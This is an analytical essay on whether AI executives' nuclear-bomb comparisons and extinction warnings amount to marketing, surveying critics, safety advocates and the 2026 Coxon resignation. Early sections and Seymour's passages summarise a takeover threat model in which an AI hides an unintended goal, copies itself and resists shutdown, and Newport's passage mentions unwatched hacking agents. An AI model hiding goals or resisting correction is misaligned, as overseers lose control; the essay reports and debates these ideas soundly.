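# AI compared to the atomic bomb: the charge that it is marketing, and the replies

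## The bomb comparison and the word "criti-hype"

Since at least 2019, people who run artificial intelligence (AI) companies have compared their work to nuclear weapons, nuclear war and the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Here, "bomb comparison" means any such statement by an AI developer. Critics charge that the comparison is marketing, because a warning that a product could kill everyone also advertises how powerful it is, as Serazio argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Safety advocates, who hold that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that policy should start from that possibility, reply that the speakers mean what they say and that events have proved them right.

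Most bomb comparisons come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind. Their leaders most often warn of extinction risk, the possibility that AI kills all or nearly all humans. In the usual account, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a system picks up a goal during training that its developers never intended, and has a reason to hide that goal while people can still correct it. Later it might copy itself onto other computers, take over laboratories or military systems, and pursue the goal at humanity's expense. Richard Seymour describes this account in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) but considers it a fantasy, because in his view a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat.

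### Danger, effort and control

A bomb comparison can be about how dangerous AI is, what building it is like, or how governments should control it. Speakers often conflate these, but they are separate claims. Someone can think that building AI resembles the Manhattan Project in scale but see no risk of extinction, or accept that risk but doubt that nuclear inspections are a workable model.

The most famous comparison of danger is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* put the total at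 more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers.

The sentence makes a modest claim, that extinction risk belongs on the same list of priorities as nuclear war. It doesn't claim that the two are equally likely or equally bad, and it gives no probability, date or mechanism. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) introduced the bomb itself. Its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and it quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory. It also included a call from the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, for the sort of conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed. The executives had signed the sentence, but it is unclear how far they would have endorsed the headline.

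The sentence also didn't commit them to anything in particular. Two months earlier, Elon Musk and many researchers had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in development, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), that letter lacked the support of executives from the major AI companies. But many signatories of the May statement had no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had left Google that year to speak freely. Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, signed, as did scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. The press release also noted that nobody from the leadership of Meta, which was building large AI models too, had signed.

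The comparison of effort is older, and its earliest well-known version was about size and inevitability and had little to do with danger. In *The ChatGPT king isn't worried, but he knows you might be*, published in March 2023, the New York Times reporter Cade Metz recalled a dinner with Altman in the summer of 2019, days after Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Altman described the Manhattan Project as a "project on the scale of OpenAI", the level of ambition to which the company aspired, and paraphrased Oppenheimer: "Technology happens because it is possible." Fox Business repeated the remark under a headline that made it sound like a warning, *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear warfare*. Fox also quoted a line from Metz's article that fits a warning less well, in which Altman called the hype over AI systems "totally out of control for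 the short term".

In July 2025, Altman drew a different comparison from the same history. On the comedian Theo Von's podcast, he likened the mood among AI researchers to that of the Manhattan Project scientists at the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, and to the question "What have we done?" Harvey's *Sam Altman’s Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* (2025) took his general point to be that people had made something that will reshape history without knowing how. Windows Central's *Sam Altman is afraid of OpenAI's GPT-5 creation* tied the comparison to one model, which OpenAI reportedly planned to launch the following month, and speculated that the company might be about to release a threat to humanity's existence. Within days, a remark about researchers' unease was being treated as a claim about how formidable the next release would be. The marketing charge depends on that reading,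 though it is hard to tell from the remark whether Altman wanted it.

Outsiders use the history in another way. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, spoke to Pillay of an "Oppenheimer moment" in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*. He was referring to the scene in the film *Oppenheimer* where the military drives the finished weapon away and its makers realise that it is no longer theirs. The Manhattan Project can therefore stand for ambition, remorse or the loss of control to the state, and a listener who hears only the name may think of any of these.

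OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023 by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, most clearly compares controlling AI to controlling nuclear technology. They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do whatever a human brain can. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for it. The International Atomic Energy Agency promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its counterpart for AI would have authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, restrict how they released their models, and set security requirements for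 those models. They thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make this feasible, much as inspectors can track nuclear material. Companies could start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into practice.

The proposal cited nuclear energy as its historical precedent, with synthetic biology as a second example. The founders did not mention the bomb, although the inspections they wanted to copy exist because of it. Their scheme would cover only systems above a certain level of capability, which nobody had yet built. They argued that companies and open-source projects should remain free to build less capable models without licences or audits, since the risks of the systems then on the market seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea soon afterwards,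 according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Metz's article appeared in March 2023, the proposal for an inspectorate on 22 May and the extinction statement on 30 May. This close timing helps explain why critics tend to treat the three as a single message.

Executives can convey that AI is enormously important without comparing it to the bomb. Hassabis has likened its social impact to that of fire or electricity, Pillay reports, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, prefers to compare it to the industrial revolution. Sundar Pichai of Google said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. The electricity comparison already makes AI sound important enough for a sales pitch. The bomb comparison adds danger, and with it a reason for governments to take part, so anyone who calls the comparison marketing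 has to explain what a company gains from the danger and the government involvement.

### Vinsel's word

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in a February 2021 blog post, defining it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such criticism depends on inflated claims about a technology and inflates them further by repeating them.

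Vinsel was writing about critics of technology, not executives who warn against their own products. In the passages Belshaw quotes in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, entrepreneurs, publicity offices and other boosters start the hype and stress the benefits. The critics keep the boosters' picture of extraordinary change but replace the benefits with horrors, "as if they take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes". Some of these critics are journalists. Others are academics, who since at least the 1990s have won grants to study the social and moral side of one "emerging technology" after another. In Vinsel's view, many of these academics took the industry's forecasts as their starting point.

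If a company announces software that can read job applicants' emotions, a critic who warns that employers will soon know everyone's inner life has accepted the company's claim. A critic can avoid this by asking whether the software works and what happens to the applicants it misjudges. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a scholarly paper on regulating "impossible AI", uses "criti-hype" for the first kind of criticism and shows how it can distort law. According to the paper, early drafts of the European Union's AI Act approached emotion-reading AI through the fear of mass emotional manipulation, which the paper considers imaginary, until campaigners drew attention to the harm such systems were actually doing. A rule written to address the exaggerated fear can fail to cover everyday uses such as hiring.

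In a 2024 essay, which NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises, Vinsel again criticises critical researchers. He complains that they flock to technologies that hardly anyone uses yet and neglect those already hurting people.

People inside the AI industry could also use the word against those who feared the technology. In February 2023 Yann LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, recommended Vinsel's post and explained criti-hype as work that magnifies a new technology's "imagined dangers" while mirroring its advocates' hype.

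### From critics to sellers

The meaning of "criti-hype" changed gradually. Belshaw came to Vinsel's post through the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks what he calls Mark Zuckerberg's "mind-control ray", the overblown claim that Meta can make people buy almost anything. That claim impresses investors, so anyone who denounces Meta for controlling minds gives its pitch some support. As in Vinsel's original scheme, the seller boasts and the critic worries about it, but attention has already shifted to who profits. The shift goes further in a single paragraph of an undated podcast note from Vice. The outlet admits that its own technology desk is fond of criti-hype, then says people tell you that AI or biogenetics could ruin us all "when they're selling something".

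By then others were making the accusation directly. The columnist Brian Merchant wrote in March 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI served a marketing strategy for someone in Altman's position. The Los Angeles Times recalled his remark when the extinction statement appeared. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* was similarly skeptical of the statement.

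In the autumn of 2026, critics were using the word in its new sense. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could well cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at the company, supported the warning and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. Seymour, writing in Jacobin, quoted Vinsel's definition word for word and said that it exactly described an industry claiming its own product could wipe out humanity. This misread Vinsel, who had meant nearly the opposite. Three weeks later *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, redefined criti-hype to fit the new sense, as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech".

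Applying the word to executives instead of critics changes the accusation. Vinsel's critics are mainly credulous. They may gain a grant or readers, but they do not own the technology, and the remedy is to stop believing press releases. An executive who makes the same claims gains directly if customers, investors or ministers believe them, which is a fair reason to discount the claims but does not prove them wrong. The heads of frontier labs see test results and unreleased models that outsiders do not, so they have better information than Vinsel's critics and also a stronger motive to shade it. Both critics and executives signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023. If its premise was inflated, Hinton and Hellman were guilty of criti-hype in the old sense and Altman in the new one. Neither sense fits Coxon well, who had just given up a job at the company whose product the warning supposedly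 promoted.

The two definitions also require different evidence. Under Vinsel's, criticism qualifies if it relies on hype and adds to it, whatever the critic believes. Jones's includes a purpose, "to promote". Seymour applies Vinsel's wording to the new target, so he can grant, as he does, that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Evidence that a lab's leaders truly fear their technology would count heavily against Jones's version of the charge but barely affect Seymour's.

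Both versions work only if the claims are hype. If a system can do what a warning says it can, the person giving the warning is not relying on hype and may be right. Even some people who use the word partly accept this. Jones dismisses the talk of extinction, but describes rogue AI that builds bioweapons or attacks critical infrastructure as a serious risk, and complains that the executives' exaggeration makes it harder for the public to take that risk seriously.

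## What the critics argue

People who call the bomb comparison marketing are usually making several claims at once. They may argue that the warnings make AI seem more powerful than it is, bring AI companies money, or draw attention away from harms AI already does. They may also argue that the warnings make the companies look indispensable to governments and let them shape the rules. Critics who agree about these effects disagree considerably about whether the speakers believe their own warnings.

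Most of these arguments were in print by the end of 2023. A *Nature* editorial that June argued that doomsday talk encouraged investment, fed a race between countries and let a narrow group of executives dominate the discussion. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called such talk a diversion by the same people who were pouring money into AI companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) recounts both. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, set out the fullest early version in *Undark*, in response to that year's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The critics of autumn 2026 mostly repeat these arguments, with far more money at stake.

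### Power

A company that warns its product might kill everyone is also telling people that the product is very powerful. Those who take the warning seriously may then assume that the product is good at the ordinary work the company sells it for. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, jokes that an AI that can wipe out civilization "can surely handle some work emails". Calo wrote that "doomsaying is great marketing", and that a business, agency or school that hears how powerful AI is will also have a more immediate worry about being left behind without it.

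Warning that a product could cause a catastrophe is still an odd way to sell it. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagined Ford publishing a glossy report saying that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that Ford can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport, who calls this kind of publicity "doom trolling", meant to show how absurd it is. But his comparison also raises a difficulty for the claim that such warnings advertise capability, because a report like that would ruin Ford. The natural answer is that the imagined AI catastrophe comes from the same competence that customers pay for, while a truck's tendency to catch fire is no part of its appeal. That answer is incomplete, because in most accounts of extinction risk the AI is not only clever enough to outwit its makers but also ignores its instructions, which sounds like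 a defect.

Critics also argue that AI is less capable than the warnings suggest. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC in May 2026 that the warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Bender and Alex Hanna had argued against AI hype a year earlier in their book *The AI Con*.

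Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin that warnings of human extinction exaggerate by exploiting a shift in the meaning of "goal". When researchers say that a language model has a goal, they mean that its engineering produces some regular behaviour. In the warnings, the goal becomes a real cause inside the machine that can generate further goals, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and preventing anyone from changing it.

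The ambiguity is real, but it may matter less than Seymour suggests. Seymour allows that attributing goals to a system can at best be a useful stance, because it predicts well what the system does in the situations researchers have tested. If it also predicted well in untested situations, a system could resist being switched off whether or not it had anything like an inner life. So the disagreement is partly about behaviour, and experiments can provide evidence about that.

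Not every critic calls the danger imaginary or the industry's claims of power unsubstantiated. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (September 2026), Newport described agents, which are programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and then carry it out. Millions of programmers use them without much trouble, but Newport argued that they become hazardous when a company gives them hacking tools, removes the model's guardrails, drops most checks on what they may do and lets them run unwatched for days. Newport thinks agents of this kind carried out that summer's autonomous hacking attacks, and expects more harm from them, though not superintelligence or extinction.

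### Money

Serazio also gives the clearest account of the investment claim. AI is extremely expensive to build, and its business model is still speculative. The investments will pay off only if people use AI in every part of their working and private lives, which they will do only if it seems extraordinarily good. Investors who have put in that much capital also need to believe they are paying for the most powerful technology in history, and a technology that could cause human extinction fits that description.

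The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that stories of rogue AI generate press and impress potential investors. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever someone warns of extinction. Timing has also added to the suspicion. In June 2026, days after filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided that its competitors agreed. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing".

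A pitch that works on investors could put off customers, though. Serazio's study of more than seventy television commercials for AI offers some evidence of this, although he doesn't draw that conclusion himself. He found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, and the commercials he describes offer help with book clubs, fan letters and eulogies. Companies seem to sell convenience when they advertise to the general public. If fear helps sell AI at all, it probably works on investors, and perhaps on executives who are afraid of falling behind.

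*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists recruitment among the benefits of extinction talk, because it makes the work sound important and prestigious. They point out that the news media also gain, since catastrophe draws readers and people tend to take pessimists for intelligent. Their list of possible benefits is useful, but it rests largely on editorials, journalism and blog posts, and they don't measure any of the effects.

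### Rules

A frightened government might turn for help to the people who seem to understand the danger, then adopt rules that suit them, an outcome known as regulatory capture. The journalist Karl Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, accused executives of trying to scare lawmakers into "passing regulation they get to write". He thinks they want rules that permit surveillance, environmental damage and breaches of privacy while hindering smaller or foreign competitors.

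Bristow and colleagues separate several mechanisms within the state claim. Fear can give the companies influence, because it can lead officials to believe that only the labs can save them. It can produce burdensome requirements that large firms can afford and small ones can't. And it can steer regulation toward future systems, so that the companies appear to welcome oversight while today's products escape it. A company that wants regulation to keep out rivals would favor heavy rules, while one that wants to keep its present products unregulated would favor light ones. OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international inspectorate exempted less capable models, which fits the aim of protecting present products better than the aim of keeping out rivals.

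Calo also pointed to national rivalry. If AI could decide the fate of humanity, American policymakers may conclude that they must not lose the race to China by investing too little or regulating too much. Calo found it telling that Altman, who had signed the extinction statement, warned that OpenAI would leave the European Union if its rules became too burdensome. The warning suggests that Altman wanted a say in which rules applied, but it fits less well with the idea that AI companies welcome regulation in general because it protects them.

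### Attention

Calo supports the distraction claim by arguing that the industry can satisfy a public preoccupied with extinction more cheaply than one concerned with the harms AI already causes. AI already makes errors, reproduces bias, helps governments and companies watch people, displaces workers and consumes a great deal of energy. Dealing with these problems requires staff and spending that shareholders dislike, and Calo noted that the market had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off privacy, security and ethics teams. "Mitigating the risk of extinction", by contrast, would probably mean vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science labs.

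Calo accepted that people can in theory worry about both extinction and AI's present harms, but he argued that money and attention are finite and that the extinction statement itself asked for "priority". Bender makes the same argument more sharply. Tech Policy Lab reports that she told the BBC the companies were in effect saying "look over here" while they damaged the environment and exploited workers. Marx likewise considers the companies' environmental harm the greater threat.

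Critics can make the distraction claim even against people who aren't selling AI. In the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised Senator Bernie Sanders, who has no AI company, for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat. The argument also comes from inside the industry. Swoboda and colleagues record that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said AI's current problems deserved full attention and was skeptical of futuristic predictions. Meta evidently saw some advantage in playing down the risk of extinction, or simply thought the fears were wrong.

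Swoboda and colleagues have examined this claim more carefully than anyone else in the debate. Most of the seven are philosophers, and one, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. They rebuilt the popular versions of the argument as two premises and a conclusion. According to the first premise, talk of existential risk has four effects:

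- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation;
- it lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
- it leads politicians to aim legislation at future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

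Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they found no evidence that extinction talk caused the increase. They offered a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT made people both keener to invest in AI and more worried about it. In any case, the extra money could pay for work on both present and future harms.

They agreed that executives are prominent in policy debates, but thought this came from the power and resources those executives already had. Tobacco and energy executives also had a large say in policy, and they typically played down risks.

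Swoboda and colleagues saw little sign that companies consistently steer discussion toward the future. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images in 2024, the company's chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. The same year, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. Such agreements would fit poorly with a strategy of advertising those risks.

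Their main example on legislation was California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also doubted the second premise, because attention isn't always zero-sum and worry about a large risk can draw attention to smaller ones. They conceded that some distraction was possible. For example, someone who fears extinction may think that cleaning training data to reduce bias achieves little. They judged the distraction argument "largely unsupported".

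This rightly puts the burden of proof on the critics, who have mostly asserted the causal steps without showing them. But it doesn't establish that there is no distraction. We can't infer from a governor's veto what lawmakers would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, and a lack of evidence for a cause means little when few people have looked for it. The reconstruction also makes the argument easier to refute than it has to be, because it requires all four effects. Calo's version requires none of them, only that attention is limited and that extinction takes some of the attention present harms would have had. Experiments on audiences can test that more directly than examples from politics can.

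### Belief and calculation

Critics who describe the same benefits disagree about whether anyone is seeking them. The arguments of Calo, Seymour, Marcus and Serazio don't depend on executives being cynical. Calo thought that most signatories of the extinction statement were genuinely concerned, and counted some of them as friends and mentors. Seymour doesn't doubt the good faith of people like Coxon and Hubinger. Marcus accepts that many people at the labs believe what they say. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales effort "intentional or not", and holds that a warning can be both an alarm and an advertisement.

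Others do allege that the industry's claims are calculated. According to Marx's headline, the industry wants people to believe it could destroy the world "So It Can Fill Its Pockets". Bode divides the speakers into engineers who have read a lot of science fiction and frighten themselves with their own "card tricks", and executives who want to oversell their software and influence the law. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) writes in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the technology giants ruthlessly cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and did it so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves.

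In June 2026 Newport argued that the companies are in the wrong whether or not they are sincere. If they believe they may destroy the economy or the species, they should stop at once and do everything they can to stop the other labs. If they don't believe it, they are spreading anxiety among millions of people for the benefit of a few shareholders.

The labs usually answer that a company can believe the danger is real and also believe that stopping alone would hand the technology to somebody less careful. Seymour calls this using the risk as the justification, and traces it to OpenAI's founding in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had acquired. Newport dismisses it as the pose of "reluctant stewards". The argument could well be a rationalisation, but people do believe their rationalisations, so continuing to build AI doesn't prove that the labs' fear is fake.

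By September Newport had changed his emphasis. He guessed that the companies pursue dangerous agents because of a quasi-religious Silicon Valley ideology, in which superintelligence will either save the world or end it. He argued that they could drop this work with almost no effect on projected revenue, and were acting "outside market interest". Marcus wrote the same week that a decade of doom talk had made the frontier labs wealthier and more powerful. The two positions are compatible, since the labs could profit from an ideology without holding it for profit. But if Newport is right that the most frightening research adds little to revenue, the profit motive explains less of the labs' behaviour than other critics suppose.

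### The wrong target

In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Hagen Blix and Glimmer object from the left to criticizing AI as hype. They define AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something it can't, so calling something hype is a technical claim about performance. They think that most of AI's harm doesn't depend on poor performance, and that hardly any of the problems would disappear if the hype did.

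One of the critics' examples is a US State Department programme that uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech conflicts with government policy. Such a system will certainly flag the wrong people, but these errors help if the aim is to deport many people and frighten others into silence, because they show that anyone could be targeted.

Blix and Glimmer agree with Bender and Hanna that talk of AI replacing workers is advertising, but they ask who it is for. The same talk is a promise to investors and employers and a threat to workers. An employer can use the threat to hold down pay even if the AI is mediocre, just as cheap furniture and fast fashion took over their markets without matching the quality of what they replaced.

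None of this contradicts the four claims about effects. It is an argument about priorities, and most of it concerns promises about AI's usefulness, although Blix and Glimmer also criticise the habit of calling "doomerism" advertising. Unlike the capability claim, their position does not get weaker as AI improves, because a system that watches people or undercuts their wages does more harm if it works well. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* complains that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with the technology, which is a fairer criticism of critics who only debunk than of Blix and Glimmer.

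### The Coxon episode

Jacob Coxon's resignation can be read as evidence for or against the marketing charge. He had spent more than two years at OpenAI and four months at Anthropic when he announced on X, on 8 September 2026, that he was leaving. He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". If anything, he said, executives and senior researchers toned down their language for the press and admitted their fear in private.

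Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two Anthropic employees backed him within hours. Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, gave his estimate of the odds and said he believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads work on how people can supervise powerful AI, added that senior employees were generally the most worried. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the labs and governments to pace AI development together. According to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), the essay also warned that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

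Critics who call the posts marketing argue that they told an enormous audience that Anthropic was close to building the most powerful technology ever made. Coxon's post alone had more than 115 million views within about a day, and Anthropic was weeks away from a planned flotation. This argument is about the posts' effect, not anyone's intent, so Coxon's denial doesn't refute it. Those who allege a deliberate campaign also need to show intent. Seymour described Hubinger's post as officially sanctioned, even approved. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* found observers split between calculated fear marketing and a "nightmare communications gaffe", which would mean nobody at Anthropic planned it. The article also pointed out that Hinton and Musk had been expressing Hubinger's view for years.

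A financial motive explains Coxon's conduct badly. Anthropic employees' shares vest after six months, and he left two months before that. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still held shares in OpenAI, which could in principle rise if investors decided that every frontier lab had extraordinary technology, but he accused OpenAI of recklessness in the same post, which would be a strange way to raise its price. He was also measured about Anthropic, saying he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors but feared that pressure to race would force it to cut corners later. A financial motive is harder to rule out for Hubinger, who stayed, although publicly admitting that the company has no plan for its central safety problem is not an obvious way to appeal to investors either.

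Some on the right also saw a sales pitch, but for government regulation. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses* (2026) argued that Coxon was selling it while casting himself as a Good Samaritan. Marcus, who thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction, defended him against claims that he was a Democratic operative or an entry-level employee.

The news outlet Zeteo then commissioned an essay from each side. Nate Soares's *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) appeared first, and Marx's reply followed a day later. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for years. He thinks that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current methods, the most likely result is that everyone dies. He wrote that a weaker view, that rushing ahead carries at least a 10 percent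 chance of extinction, had "gone mainstream" among AI researchers. Soares also raised Newport's question of why worried companies don't stop. He wants them to, so his position is hard to square with the theory that extinction warnings serve the labs. Marx advised caution about the industry's account of AI and compared it to a science fiction film. The essays partly addressed different questions, since Soares mainly argued about what AI would do and Marx about why people in the industry make such predictions.

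### Benefit and truth

A warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim because of where it came from or whose interests it serves. A locksmith who says your lock is easy to pick would like to sell you a new one, but you can find out whether he is right by examining the lock.

A speaker's motive affects how much weight a warning deserves as evidence, because the weight depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give the warning if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose a listener puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not there was any danger, the listener should stay at 5 percent. If the company is twice as likely to issue it when the danger is real, the odds double to 2 to 19, or just under 10 percent. A selfish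 motive makes the company more likely to warn even when there is no danger, which moves the listener's estimate back toward 5 percent. Going below 5 percent would make sense only if companies were more likely to warn when there was nothing to fear.

Evidence that the labs profit from their warnings can justify disregarding what they say, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. Bristow and colleagues report that some researchers who work on AI's present harms would like safety advocates to admit that extinction talk benefits companies "regardless of the validity of that concern". Safety advocates can admit this without weakening their case, provided the case doesn't rest on the authority of lab executives.

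The labs' share prices have no bearing on whether the warnings are true, so critics who think they are false need separate arguments, and several offer them. Calo saw no obvious path in 2023 from models that predict the next word to a machine with hostile intent. Newport considers the abilities of language models too uneven for agents built on them to become superintelligent. Marcus says he has never seen a convincing account of how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill people to killing everyone. On the other side, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Soares helped to write, argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, that superintelligent systems would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. Seymour's thermostat argument is aimed at the step about goals.

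It is just as much a mistake to assume that the insiders are right because they are sincere. Ball complains that journalists covering Coxon and Hubinger assumed that people who make the technology must know best. Marcus argues that Coxon could testify to what his colleagues believed, having worked among them for about three years, but that whether they are right about the fate of humanity is partly outside his expertise. Axios argued for taking the insiders seriously because they see unreleased models, but admitted in the same article that warnings this vague are impossible to check. Access to those models probably makes insiders better judges of what AI can do next year, but it helps them much less in predicting how a war between people and machines would end.

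Different evidence bears on each of the claims, and a critic can be right about one and wrong about the rest.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability:** warnings make AI seem more powerful than it is | People who hear an extinction warning rate AI as better at ordinary tasks, and the warnings run ahead of what systems can do | Listeners come away more afraid but no more impressed, or systems go on to do what the warnings described |
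| **Investment:** warnings bring the companies money | Funding or valuations rise after warnings by more than new products and revenue can explain | Money follows products and revenue, companies that avoid such warnings raise it just as easily, or investors treat the warnings as bad news |
| **State:** warnings make the companies look indispensable and let them shape the rules | Frightened officials rely on the labs for advice and adopt rules that favour them | Officials turn to independent experts, or respond with limits that the labs oppose and that cost them more than their rivals |
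| **Distraction:** warnings draw attention from present harms | Concern, funding and legislation for present harms fall as talk of extinction grows | Both kinds of concern rise together, or people who hear about extinction care as much about present harms as before |
| **Insincerity:** the speakers don't believe the warnings (only some critics allege this) | Leaders are calmer in private than in public and give up nothing of value because of the danger | Private statements match or exceed the public ones, and speakers accept losses that a cynic would avoid |

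## What close readings of executives' writing show

Some critics say that AI companies present themselves as indispensable. Anyone can check this claim against what the companies' leaders have published. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) does so with two essays, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* from September 2024 and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* from October 2024. Altman's essay is about a thousand words long, and Amodei's is roughly ten times that.

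In their essays, Altman promises shared prosperity, and Amodei imagines the defeat of most diseases and a doubled human lifespan. Neither essay compares AI to the atomic bomb, so they can help show whether executives write as though the world needs their companies, but not what talk of catastrophe adds to that impression.

### Barkett's four operations

Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, which examines how wording, grammar and omissions distribute power by showing who acts and who benefits, and by leaving some people's decisions unmentioned. The guiding concept is the "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared and publicly performed picture of a desirable future that technology will deliver. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed it by studying governments, including how the United States promoted nuclear power through its "Atoms for Peace" programme. Barkett extends it to private companies,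 which don't answer to voters for the futures they promote. Barkett analyses each essay separately, then compares the two and finds four rhetorical operations in both, despite their differences in length and tone.

In the self-exemption move, a writer rejects the role of prophet and then takes it up. Amodei says he had avoided writing about AI's benefits partly because companies that do so sound like propagandists, and because he dislikes leaders who talk like a prophet bringing salvation. He then predicts cures for most diseases. Barkett doesn't consider this ordinary hedging, which would narrow the claims that follow, or evidence of bad faith. Amodei does narrow his claims later in the essay. He lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of experiments and the laws of physics, and rejects the idea that powerful AI would transform the world in days. Barkett thinks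 this list mainly makes the optimistic numbers look calculated.

Teleological naturalization means presenting the result of particular people's decisions as where history was going anyway. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, with the Intelligence Age next. He reduces decades of rival research programmes and expensive bets to "deep learning worked", which leaves out the people who chose and funded the work. Amodei writes that humanity was "already headed" toward democracy and the rule of law, and that AI can get it there faster.

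A qualified acknowledgment admits a problem but immediately makes it part of an optimistic story. Altman grants that the story won't be entirely positive, but says the upside is so great that we owe it to the future to work out how to handle the risks. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quoted a briefer example: "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems."

The label fits Altman better than Amodei. Barkett reads Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" as a promise that AI will make the triumph of liberal democracy permanent. But Amodei calls that outcome "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and sees no strong reason to think that AI inherently favours democracy. With these concessions, he describes an outcome people would have to fight for rather than one AI will bring about.

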